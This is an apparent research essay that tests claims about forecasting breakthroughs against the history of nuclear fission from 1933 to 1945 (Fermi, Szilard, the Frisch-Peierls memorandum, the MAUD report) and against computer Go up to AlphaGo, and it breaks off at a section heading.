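Szilard had no laboratory and no radium. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium, and sent to Oxford for a block of beryllium, which gives off slow neutrons when radium is placed inside it. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn pointed this source at uranium, and that afternoon they saw fast neutrons coming out. Fermi and Anderson were running a different experiment with a source that gave off energetic neutrons. Szilard pointed out that these might be knocking extra neutrons out of the uranium without splitting it. Fermi did not think this was a serious problem, but he borrowed Szilard's source and still found the extra neutrons. Both groups sent their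 papers to the Physical Review on 16 March. Joliot's team in Paris had found the same thing and published first.

Fermi's doubt about whether neutrons came out had therefore lasted about five weeks. Weart notes that on 24 February a science news service had already quoted him as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. That is compatible with a 10% chance, but it doesn't sound like the view of someone who thought the idea was nuts.

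### From water to graphite

The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. This made a chain reaction look "only barely possible", in Weart's words, since it would work only if fewer than half of those neutrons were lost before causing another fission.

A chain reaction could lose neutrons in several ways. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and accounts for most of the fission. So the neutrons have to pass through a moderator, a substance that slows them down by collisions. As they slow, they pass through a range of speeds at which uranium-238, the common form, tends to absorb them without splitting. The moderator absorbs some as well.

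In the spring of 1939 Anderson, Fermi and Szilard tried water as their first moderator. They packed uranium oxide into long tin cans and counted neutrons by measuring the radioactivity of a large tank of manganese solution. The uranium gave out more neutrons than it absorbed, and Szilard says they were inclined to conclude that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. If he remembered this correctly, Fermi was briefly too optimistic, a few months after saying "Nuts!"

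George Placzek, a physicist from Cornell, talked them out of using water on a visit. The hydrogen in water absorbs neutrons, so they would have to use less water. But with less water, the neutrons would take longer to slow down and spend more time at the speeds at which uranium-238 absorbs them. Placzek recommended helium instead, which Fermi found so impractical that he joked about it. Szilard gave up on water immediately, while Fermi kept looking for an arrangement that would work. Anderson credits the experiment, which he says made it clear that hydrogen absorbed too many neutrons. He says they also learned from it to put the uranium in lumps, which reduced the losses to uranium-238.

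That July Szilard calculated that graphite, a form of carbon, looked very promising, and he wrote to Fermi on the 8th urging a large experiment without delay. Fermi was also interested in graphite, but he was spending the summer at the University of Michigan on a problem about cosmic rays, and he did not return to the chain reaction until January 1940. His delay is only limited evidence that he thought a chain reaction was possible but not urgent, because he and Szilard had no graphite to work with until Szilard persuaded the government to pay for it.

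When a ton and a half of graphite arrived, Fermi and Anderson stacked it and measured how many neutrons it absorbed. They used rhodium foil, which loses half its radioactivity in 44 seconds, so Fermi had to run with it down the corridor to a counter in his office. Graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be the obvious choice.

They still needed to know whether uranium and graphite together would give a k above 1, but they had far too little material for a full-size reactor. Fermi found a way to test this with a small column of uranium and graphite. He put a neutron source at the bottom and measured how quickly the neutron density fell with height. The column was too small to sustain a chain reaction because most neutrons leaked out, but he could calculate the leakage. If the density fell more slowly than it would from leakage alone, k would exceed 1 in a structure large enough for leakage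 not to matter.

By the end of September 1941, Fermi's group had enough graphite and uranium oxide to build a column eight feet square and eleven feet high. Members of the Columbia football team packed the oxide into cans. The experiment gave a neutron reproduction factor, k, of 0.87, below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

A k of 0.87 would have to rise by about 15% to reach 1. Anderson writes that he and his colleagues could think of enough improvements in the purity, density and arrangement of the uranium to find the prospects "fairly promising". This was about fourteen months before the reactor ran, roughly as long as the Wrights had between solving their control problem and flying.

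From then on the forecasts became more precise. The work moved to Chicago in the spring of 1942. The group began planning the reactor in early July, as soon as it was clear that enough pure uranium and graphite would arrive by November. Between mid-September and mid-November they built and measured sixteen more test piles. They started on the reactor itself on 16 November. Once it was fifteen layers high, they counted neutrons at the end of every shift, and Fermi used the counts to estimate how much bigger it had to be. They knew in advance that the 57th layer would make it big enough and that Anderson's shift would finish that layer in the night before 2 December. Fermi made Anderson promise not to start the reaction without him.

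The next day a colleague pulled out the last control strip a little at a time, and Fermi used a pocket slide rule to predict each reading before checking it. The finished reactor had a k of about 1.0006.

Yudkowsky allows that Fermi no longer had his doubts three months before this, but Anderson's account suggests that he lost them much earlier. After the first paper on fission in March 1939, and perhaps while the graphite was still on order, Fermi told Anderson to stay with natural uranium and promised, "We'll be the first to make the chain reaction." This is a former assistant's memory of an encouraging remark, not a probability estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with Fermi thinking a chain reaction was only ten per cent likely.

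Fermi's doubts about a bomb lasted longer. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) dates his change of mind to 1941. The physicist Mark Oliphant visited him that spring and found him uninterested in bombs and concerned only with whether a reactor would work. Anyone who asked Fermi in 1940 how near nuclear energy was could therefore have got a hopeful answer if they meant a reactor, or a doubtful one if they meant a weapon.

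### The missing fifty years

Yudkowsky also attributes to Fermi the remark that net power from fission was at best fifty years off, which would be more damaging than the 10% if it were genuine. He dates the remark to about two years before the reactor. He had already made nearly the same claim in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, where he noted that the two-year interval was from memory. Both passages therefore rest on the same recollection and count as one piece of evidence.

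Nobody seems to have traced the remark to a source. The closest match is Weart's statement that in the spring of 1939 the French physicists, like Bohr and Fermi, thought an atomic bomb unlikely for many years, if ever. Yudkowsky's version also combines a long delay with doubt about whether it could be done at all. But Weart's sentence is a historian's summary, concerns a bomb rather than power, describes views from 1939 rather than 1940, and contains no figure. Weart adds that the physicists were entirely correct about the kind of bomb they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium.

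The date is also odd, because in 1940 Fermi had just learned that graphite would serve as a moderator, and Anderson describes him as having returned to the problem with enthusiasm. Fermi could conceivably have been talking about useful power rather than a chain reaction when he said fifty years. The Chicago reactor never ran above 200 watts, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. Fifty years would still have been much too long, but the Chicago reactor would not have refuted it.

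Someone may have misremembered Wilbur Wright's fifty-year estimate as Fermi's, but that is only a guess. Unless a source turns up, the remark should not count as evidence, and the case against Fermi as a forecaster rests on his 10% estimate.

### Was ten per cent too low?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, so one event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

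The chain reaction is some evidence that Fermi was too pessimistic, though far from proof. Suppose a reader initially thinks Fermi was equally likely to be well calibrated or to be a pessimist whose "10 per cent" events happened 30 per cent of the time. The chain reaction was three times as likely if he was a pessimist, so the reader should raise the probability that he was one from 50 to 75 per cent.

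But this calculation assumes that the reader would have heard about the forecast either way. If fission had released no neutrons, Fermi's doubt would have been correct but uninteresting, and Szilard would have had no reason to record it. If a perfectly calibrated physicist gives 10% to each of a hundred ideas, about ten will succeed, and someone collecting stories about breakthroughs will find those ten. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a post on forecasting, advises people who want to correct this bias in themselves to write down lots of negative predictions. We have only one such prediction from Fermi, and it survives because the outcome he thought unlikely happened.

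In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that Fermi's 10% estimate was unreasonable even given what was known at the time. He saw no physical reason to put the chance of a chain reaction so low. Nobody had demonstrated one by January 1939, but this was little evidence against it, because nobody would have done so by then even if it was possible. He thought existing physics implied by default that a chain reaction was possible, and that finding it impossible would have meant learning a new fact about nature. He suspected that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and would have said 1% if he had anticipated Rabi's reply. He conceded that this might be unkind to a man famous for his estimates.

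Several commenters under the post raised objections from physics. One was that nobody had seen fission release a neutron before March 1939, and the surplus neutrons might all have stayed in the fragments and decayed into protons. The discovery that neutrons did come out was therefore a new fact, and Yudkowsky's rule about new facts gave no reason to expect one result over the other. Anderson, who was working on the problem at the time, likewise writes that nothing then known guaranteed the emission of neutrons, and that researchers had to observe and measure it.

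The commenters also pointed out that releasing neutrons is not enough to sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-238 releases neutrons when a fast neutron splits it, but most of them slow down before they can split another nucleus, and uranium-238 then captures them. Uranium-235 is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it has a half-life of about 700 million years. If it had decayed somewhat faster, too little would have been left by 1939. One commenter guessed that perhaps one in ten of the isotopes that can split would sustain a chain reaction, which would make Fermi's figure about right, but did not check this against the data.

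A more general argument against a chain reaction was that uranium ore does not explode in the ground. If engineers could produce a reaction that nature did not, its difficulty would have to fall in the narrow range between happening by itself and being impossible. Yudkowsky answered that any material that could explode by itself would have done so long ago, and that engineers can purify and arrange what remains in ways that nature does not, so the absence of natural explosions is much weaker evidence against a reactor than it seems. His argument is stronger, since the Chicago reactor was such an arrangement.

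The point about uranium-235 partly changed his mind. In a follow-up post, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, he wrote that Fermi's estimate "may have actually been justifiable", though he still did not see why it should be 10% and not 2% or 50%. He asked readers for other cases of scientific pessimism that was wrong but reasonable, because he could think of only one, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Sun. In 2017 he cited Fermi's 90% again without mentioning any of this.

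Yudkowsky probably conceded for the wrong reason. When Fermi spoke to Rabi and Szilard, he did not know that uranium-235 was the isotope that mattered. Niels Bohr suggested it soon afterwards, and the Columbia physicists had to wait months for a sample pure enough to test the idea. The scarcity of uranium-235 shows that the chain reaction came closer to being impossible than Yudkowsky had assumed, but Fermi cannot have based his estimate on it. A better defence of the estimate is that Fermi had no measurements to go on.

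The strength of that defence depends on which question Fermi was answering. If he meant the chance that fission released neutrons at all, 10% looks too low. He had given the argument for them a few days earlier and thought it worth testing at once, and Szilard had concluded from the same neutron surplus that they were very likely. If he meant the chance of a working chain reaction, 10% is much easier to defend. Even after the neutrons were detected, the margin was thin, water failed as a moderator, and the first large test in 1941 fell short. Szilard had told Rabi only that neutrons *might* lead to a chain reaction, so he and Fermi may not have been far apart on that question.

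Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms is stronger if Fermi's estimate was reasonable. If Fermi was only posing, a more careful physicist could have given a higher figure from the same facts, as Szilard apparently did, and people who wanted a warning would just have had to ask the right expert. If 10% was a fair estimate, even the best-informed physicist in the field could not have given a higher figure in January 1939, though he could have given a much higher one by the end of March.

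### Acting on ten per cent

Rabi did not dispute Fermi's number. He objected to the word "remote", and the quarrel that followed was about what to do.

Szilard said that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Byers quotes Szilard as saying that they rarely disagreed about scientific or technical matters but disagreed from the very start about principles of action. Szilard is therefore a less impressive forecaster than the story suggests. According to Anderson, when Szilard pressed for the graphite experiment he had no hard evidence that it would work, and argued that it was too risky to assume otherwise. That is an equally good reason to act whether the probability is 10% or 90%, so his actions reveal little about what probability he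 had in mind.

Fermi acted on his 10% estimate by going to the laboratory. Measuring first was sensible, since the decisive experiment took one afternoon once the equipment was there. One commenter made this defence in 2013, asking what else Fermi should have done when the answer was so close. Another replied that a patient with a 10% chance of dying that year would not treat the risk as an interesting research question.

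Waiting did not work for secrecy, because physicists cannot take back a published result. On 2 February, before anyone in New York had detected neutrons from fission, Szilard wrote to Joliot asking him to consider holding back any paper on them. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on other business and did not mention secrecy. Weart thinks this strengthened the impression in Paris that Szilard was acting alone, and that the French might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it.

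In March Szilard and his friend Edward Teller argued for keeping the Columbia results secret too. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that he was outvoted and arranged for the journal to be asked to wait. When the French paper appeared, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. George Pegram, the head of the department, eventually decided to publish everything. Physicists did not achieve fairly complete censorship until more than a year later.

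*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, follows Rabi's reply with the words "Fermi reconsidered", but Szilard said that his difference with Fermi on that first day lasted throughout. Fermi changed his mind about the physics when he saw the neutrons, but not about how forcefully to talk about it. That March, already knowing that uranium released neutrons, he went to Washington to tell a group of Navy men what might follow. Nothing came of it, and Anderson thinks this was very likely because Fermi and Pegram used cautious language.

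## Physicists who saw nuclear energy coming, 1933 to 1945

The best-known example of a scientist who saw a breakthrough coming also comes from nuclear energy. Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. By July 1941 a British committee had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and when the first one could be ready. If Szilard and the committee knew what was coming, experts can warn us of a breakthrough, and Yudkowsky's choice of Fermi as his example looks selective.

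### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion on turning one element into another at a British Association meeting in Leicester. Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), mentions a "timely word of warning" to people who hoped to get power this way, because such hopes were "the merest moonshine". In a longer version from The Times, reproduced on Today in Science History, Rutherford calls the energy from breaking up atoms "a very poor kind of thing".

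He was right about the method physicists were then using. At the same meeting John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that accelerated protons to 700,000 electronvolts and had split lithium nuclei. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 25 times the proton's energy, so the process would release as much energy as it used if one proton in 25 split a nucleus. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, and far fewer than one proton in a million succeeded.

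Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and the Nature report predicts that it will prove a very powerful weapon of research. Rutherford knew about the particle that would make nuclear power possible, but like everyone else, he did not know of a reaction that absorbed one neutron and released more than one.

It is unclear how far ahead Rutherford meant to look. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he made clear that he was speaking only of the methods and knowledge then available. But Szilard's editors quote a passage from a 1939 biography in which Rutherford says of commercially useful atomic energy that physicists are "not likely ever to be able" to control it. The qualified remark is a fair description of 1933, but "ever" makes it a forecast, which power stations refuted in the 1950s. According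 to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford also feared that people might release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace, which is hard to square with being sure that they never could release it.

### A chain reaction without an element

Szilard had fled Germany in the spring of 1933 and was living in London, where he read in the newspapers that Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". He was still thinking about this on a walk when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed, he realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. He did not know whether such an element existed, or what experiments would find it. This is Szilard's own account from nearly thirty years later, and historians dispute the exact day.

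Szilard could picture the consequences because he had read H. G. Wells's novel The World Set Free the year before. In the book, written in 1913, artificial radioactivity is discovered in 1933, about when Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie actually discovered it, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. He had taken the book for fiction. It was a better forecast than anything the physicists produced for the next 25 years, but in 1914 nobody could have known that it deserved more attention than Wells's novel about a Martian invasion.

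Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. Going by the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into, so breaking it up would release energy, and perhaps it only needed a neutron to set it off. But the published mass of helium was wrong. With modern values, in atomic mass units, the sum is:

- beryllium: 9.0122
- two helium atoms and a neutron: 2 × 4.0026 + 1.0087 = 9.0139

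A beryllium nucleus weighs less than the pieces it splits into, so it is stable and breaking it takes energy. The difference is so small that an error of about one part in 5,000 in the mass of helium is enough to make beryllium seem unstable. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the mistake.

Szilard could not interest other physicists. He told Patrick Blackett that they ought to test whether a large mass of beryllium would sustain a chain reaction, and Blackett replied that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. G. P. Thomson, who seven years later chaired the committee that urged the British government to build a bomb, was no more enthusiastic. Szilard then planned to hire somebody to test all 92 elements one by one, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, which Weizmann tried but failed to raise.

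The money might not have helped. Fermi's group in Rome did a similar survey in 1934, bombarding more than sixty elements, including uranium. They had wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to block its natural radiation, but the foil also stopped the fragments that would have revealed fission. The German chemist Ida Noddack sent Fermi a paper suggesting that the uranium might be splitting, but he thought it too speculative.

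Szilard, however, would have been looking for neutrons instead of fragments, and he had a good tool for that. In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers, a physicist at a London hospital, showed that radium makes beryllium give off slow neutrons. He used this kind of source in his uranium experiment of March 1939. With a suitable detector he might have found the neutrons years earlier, but he had no particular reason to try uranium.

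Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934 and later assigned the part about chain reactions to the British Admiralty, because only the government could keep a patent secret. He wanted secrecy because he thought a chain reaction could set off violent explosions. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives another motive in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). He thinks Szilard was using the patent to get official attention and money. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, leaves his purpose open and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

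The patent was also mostly wrong. In an early draft, Szilard named uranium and thorium as elements that might be unstable in the right way, but he dropped that passage from the final version. He relied on clusters of two or four neutrons, which he thought would pass between two elements and keep the reaction going. Szilard asked about the patent after the war, when everyone knew that chain reactions worked. Michael Perrin of the British Ministry of Supply replied that it seemed to depend on isotopes for which there was still no evidence, and that it would be invalid in law (Perrin, 1949).

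Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable. His judgment seems fair to the officials who filed the patent and did nothing. Szilard had correctly worked out what would follow if a certain kind of reaction existed, but he had no evidence that it did, and his best example depended on a misprinted or mismeasured weight for helium.

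### Giving up as fission was discovered

By 1938 Szilard was studying indium, which took on more kinds of radioactivity under neutron bombardment than it should have. Two weeks of experiments at Rochester, New York, showed him he could explain this without supposing neutrons split indium. He then abandoned the whole idea. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because, as he later put it, he "couldn't make the process work". Anderson dates the discovery of fission in Berlin to the next day.

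Szilard probably heard about fission in the second half of January, because Niels Bohr brought the news to America and landed in New York on the 16th. Szilard himself remembered hearing it early in the month. He cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January and sent a follow-up letter on 2 February, the day he wrote to Joliot about secrecy.

Szilard gave up on the chain reaction at exactly the wrong time, but his judgement in those months had not failed in general. In September 1938, after a week of listening to radio news about the Munich crisis, he became convinced that war would come within a year, and he resigned his post at Oxford. He describes this in drafts for his memoirs, *America 1938 through November 1940*. War came eleven months after the Munich agreement.

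Szilard was among both the foresighted and the discouraged physicists. From 1933 he correctly understood what a suitable reaction would mean, and he never changed his mind about that. But he was mistaken about which elements might provide it, and he later decided, also mistakenly, that the search had failed. Anderson writes that Szilard "had to wait five years" for the right reaction, but does not mention that he had given up on finding it.

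Szilard's letter to the Admiralty is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than either story in the 2017 essay. The letter is dated, whereas Wright's and Fermi's remarks survive only in later recollections. It also came from the person most inclined to believe in a chain reaction, less than four years before one ran in Chicago. Anyone guided by his confidence would have expected a breakthrough for five years without seeing one, then stopped expecting it just before it came. Szilard could not have done much better by thinking harder about his own progress, because the missing discovery came from two chemists in another country who were not looking for it.

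But the years of thought were not wasted. Wellerstein thinks they left Szilard better prepared than anyone else to see what fission meant.

### How much uranium, and by when

After the discovery of fission, physicists could begin to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. In early 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, expected it to take tons of ordinary uranium, and thought the reaction would die out even with that much. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes how he took his unpublished calculation to Otto Frisch, who asked a few days later what would happen with pure uranium-235. They worked out an answer and wrote it up for the British government that March.

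A lump of uranium-235 explodes only if it is big enough for neutrons to hit nuclei before they escape. The average distance a neutron travels before causing a fission, called the mean free path, is 1/(N × σ). Here N is the number of nuclei in each cubic centimetre and σ is the fission cross-section, the effective size of the target that each nucleus presents. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, took a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which makes N about 3.8 × 10²², and a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. They put the critical radius at 0.8 times the mean free path:

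- mean free path: 1/(3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm
- critical radius: 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm

A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested a kilogram for a bomb. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the correct critical mass for a bare sphere as 46 kg, nearly 80 times their 600 grams.

Frisch and Peierls's main mistake was the cross-section, which was about eight times too large by modern measurements. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) puts it at twenty times the value known in 1940. The critical mass depends on the cube of the radius, so correcting the cross-section alone would have raised their answer almost 600-fold, to about 350 kg. But they also ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them, which stay in the metal longer and lower the critical mass. Uranium is also denser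 than they assumed, which lowers it further. These errors partly cancelled the larger one, and they were right, partly through luck, that a bomb needed kilograms and not tons.

The government set up a committee under Thomson, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. Chadwick noticed that the memorandum's cross-section was much bigger than an American measurement, and began measuring it properly at Liverpool with Frisch. By July 1941 the committee had a new estimate that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and now considered the bomb practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war. A plant to make enough uranium-235 for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and Imperial Chemical Industries thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

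| | Memorandum, March 1940 | MAUD report, July 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium for one bomb | about 1 kg | about 11 kg | about 64 kg of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb |
| Explosive force | 1,000 tons of dynamite in the summary, about 10,000 tons of TNT in the calculation | 1,800 tons of TNT | about 15,000 tons of TNT |
| Material for the first bomb | no date | end of 1943 | summer of 1945 |

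The memorandum's larger figure for the explosive yield was closer to the truth than MAUD's, although its figure for the mass was badly wrong. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) finds that the yield figure was within about a factor of two of the yields of both wartime bombs.

MAUD's date for the first bomb was about a year and a half too early, mostly because the work started late. In the summer of 1941 the committee estimated that a bomb would take two and a half years, and warned that any considerable delay in starting would delay the bomb by as much. The Americans did not begin a full production programme until late 1942, and they had a bomb a little over two and a half years later. MAUD's estimate of how long the work would take was very good, though the Americans spent vastly more than the committee had imagined.

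Later forecasts were closer. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, expected bomb production to start around the beginning of 1945 at a cost of $400 million. It started about six months late and cost $2 billion. Wellerstein thinks Bush's date was accurate partly by coincidence, because the project did not go as Bush had planned. At the end of 1944 General Leslie Groves, who headed the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, expected the first uranium bomb by about 1 August 1945. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he also expected enough material to test the plutonium design in early July. That test took place on 16 July, and the uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

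### What outsiders could see

In 1939, people outside the leading group could see a great deal of what was coming, whereas Yudkowsky's essay suggests that such people may see little. On 30 January, two weeks after Bohr landed, the agency Science Service sent newspapers a story about a world on the brink of atomic power. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people responded to fission in 1939, describes how they almost immediately recognised it as a likely way of harnessing the atom. In May, Adler and von Halban (1939) warned in Nature, in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, that a system with a high concentration of uranium might explode. A year later, the New York Times ran a front-page article about the power in uranium-235.

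Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, describes the belief that the idea of nuclear weapons was secret before Hiroshima as one of the biggest misconceptions about the Manhattan Project. Within months of the discovery of fission, the German chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to their War Office that the new physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any other. According to MIRI's summary, Joliot's paper on neutrons caused several world powers to start nuclear programmes.

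Nuclear research then largely disappeared from the journals. Bernstein's *Secrets* recounts that the discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war. The young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the gap. He had a personal reason to look, because no American had responded to his 1940 discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. A bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, wrote to Stalin that the West must be working on nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union should do the same.

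Flyorov's inference was clever, but popular accounts overstate its importance. Scientific Russia's anniversary article, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that Soviet intelligence had reported on the British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941. Until then the Soviets had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

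The lack of published articles on fission was also weaker evidence than Flerov thought. Physicists began withholding their work on their own initiative, and Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, attributes the early restrictions largely to a small group of foreign-born scientists around Szilard. The restrictions were fairly complete by the second half of 1940, when the American government had no plan to build a bomb. Flerov's conclusion would have been wrong about the United States then, though it was right by the time he wrote to Stalin. A careful reader could infer from the missing articles that somebody thought fission was important enough to hide, but not how soon a bomb might be built.

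Outsiders knew very little about when the bomb would be ready. Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, had the reactor project on his campus for years, but according to Szilard, Hutchins learned only in the spring of 1945 that a bomb was close. Even Szilard, who was on the project, was never told the date of the first test. He worked out that it must be near when the army forbade the Chicago scientists to telephone Los Alamos, the laboratory building the bomb.

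Secrecy also kept information from insiders. In 1940 and 1941 the chemist Harold Urey was under orders not to discuss uranium-235 separation with Fermi and Szilard. Szilard thought this was why no physicist in America could tell the government that a bomb needed only a practicable amount of uranium-235. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference that if the leading scientists can't see something coming, no one can, because Fermi and Szilard knew less than a committee in London after the US government had divided up the work.

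### Could anyone have picked the right forecaster?

Yudkowsky and Soares now use Szilard as an example themselves. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, they argue that a person can sometimes realise that a technology is possible and so know before everyone else that the world is heading for drastic change. They go straight from Szilard's street crossing in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" in 1939, and leave out beryllium and the withdrawn patent. They also write that Fermi lost the argument about publication, but the Columbia papers came out as he wanted. Anderson's account contradicts their claim that Fermi remained a sceptic almost until his reactor ran.

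Their lesson is compatible with the 2017 essay, because people can foresee that something is possible without knowing when it will happen. Szilard gave no date in 1933, but the MAUD Committee did, and its forecast is harder to reconcile with the essay.

Defenders can answer with a point Yudkowsky made in 2017. He granted that some forecaster might have said "decades" when a breakthrough was decades away and "five years" when it was five, but doubted that anyone could have picked that person out from all the others making predictions. This seems right for the years before fission was discovered. Rutherford was the leading nuclear physicist of the time, while Szilard was an unemployed refugee with a patent based on particles that nobody had seen. An official who believed Szilard in 1934 would have had no principled reason to reject other inventors who claimed to have secret weapons.

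The reply is weaker for 1940 and 1941. The British government could have Frisch and Peierls's claim tested instead of guessing whether to trust them over Bohr. It gave the claim to a committee that included people inclined to doubt it. The committee spent about a year measuring cross-sections, designing a separation plant and asking manufacturers for estimates. Chadwick found the error in the memorandum, but the case for a bomb still held. Thomson, who had shown no interest in Szilard's idea in the 1930s, endorsed a conclusion he had not expected to reach.

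The Americans were slower. In March 1939 George Pegram told the Navy about a possible explosive a million times as powerful as any known, but added, "My own feeling is that the probabilities are against this." By 1941 the official American view was that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were too difficult to be worth the effort. When the MAUD findings reached Washington that summer, the chairman of the government's uranium committee did not pass them on. A British visitor who came to find out what had happened to them persuaded Bush and other senior scientists in person. In October the government committed itself to exploring full-scale development, and on 6 November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported to the academy's president that fission weapons might come to dominate warfare within a few years.

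A good forecast did sit unread for a while, as a defender of the essay would expect. But once the right people read it, they recognized its quality. It took only a few dozen people in two governments to act on it, and they did so without public alarm or the general agreement that Yudkowsky thinks people need before they will act.

The defenders still have two points. The war made the decision much easier, because Britain and the United States feared a German bomb and would have been willing to act on a fairly low probability. Experts elsewhere also read the same published physics and disagreed. In February 1941 the Ukrainian physicist Viktor Maslov made a last attempt to interest the Soviet defence commissar in a military programme (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*), against strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow. Maslov was right,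 but an official in Moscow had little to go on except the reputations of Maslov's critics.

In the summer of 1941, British experts were confident that an atomic bomb could be built, while American and Soviet experts were doubtful. An official who could have seen all three groups' advice would have been misled by following the majority. Asking each group how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and how they had measured it, would have led to the right answer, because only the British had put those questions at the centre of their work.

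## Forecasts of when computers would master Go, 1997 to 2016

Go is a cleaner test of insiders' forecasts than the bomb, because programmers could measure their progress every year and everyone agreed on what winning meant. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom many consider the best player of all time, 4–1. Many people had expected this to take at least another ten years, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

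### Why chess methods failed at Go

A chess program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it reaches and works backwards to the best move. The scoring can be crude. Deep Blue counted a pawn as one point and a knight or bishop as three, then added points for positional factors. It scored about 200 million positions a second.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) calculated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look seven moves ahead for each side, even after skipping most of the possibilities. It would also struggle to evaluate the positions it found, because one stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. *Artificial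 Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) points out that even professionals cannot say exactly what makes a position good.

Programmers therefore tried to write down what good players know. David Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, recognised some 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten moves a turn. Fotland told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

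Monte Carlo methods avoid having to judge an unfinished position. The program plays random moves to the end of the game, where the result is easy to count, and repeats this many times to see which first moves win most often. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, recounts that the first such program was weaker than the hand-written ones, and that little happened for ten years until Bouzy and Helmstetter tried again in 2003. The breakthrough came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone and Sylvain Gelly's MoGo were among the first to use. It spends most of its random games on the moves that look most promising. A common rule is to try the move with the highest value of

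w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here w is the number of wins in the n random games that began with that move, N is the total number of random games from the position, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have won often, and the second is larger for moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose c is 1 and there are only two moves. One has won 60 of 100 games and scores 0.82. The other has won 5 of 10 and scores 1.19, so the program tries it again.

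Late in 2014, programmers began to add deep neural networks to their Go programs. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. Nobody had managed to write down the judgement this takes, but AlphaGo learned it from examples.

### A hundred years, ten years, ten years

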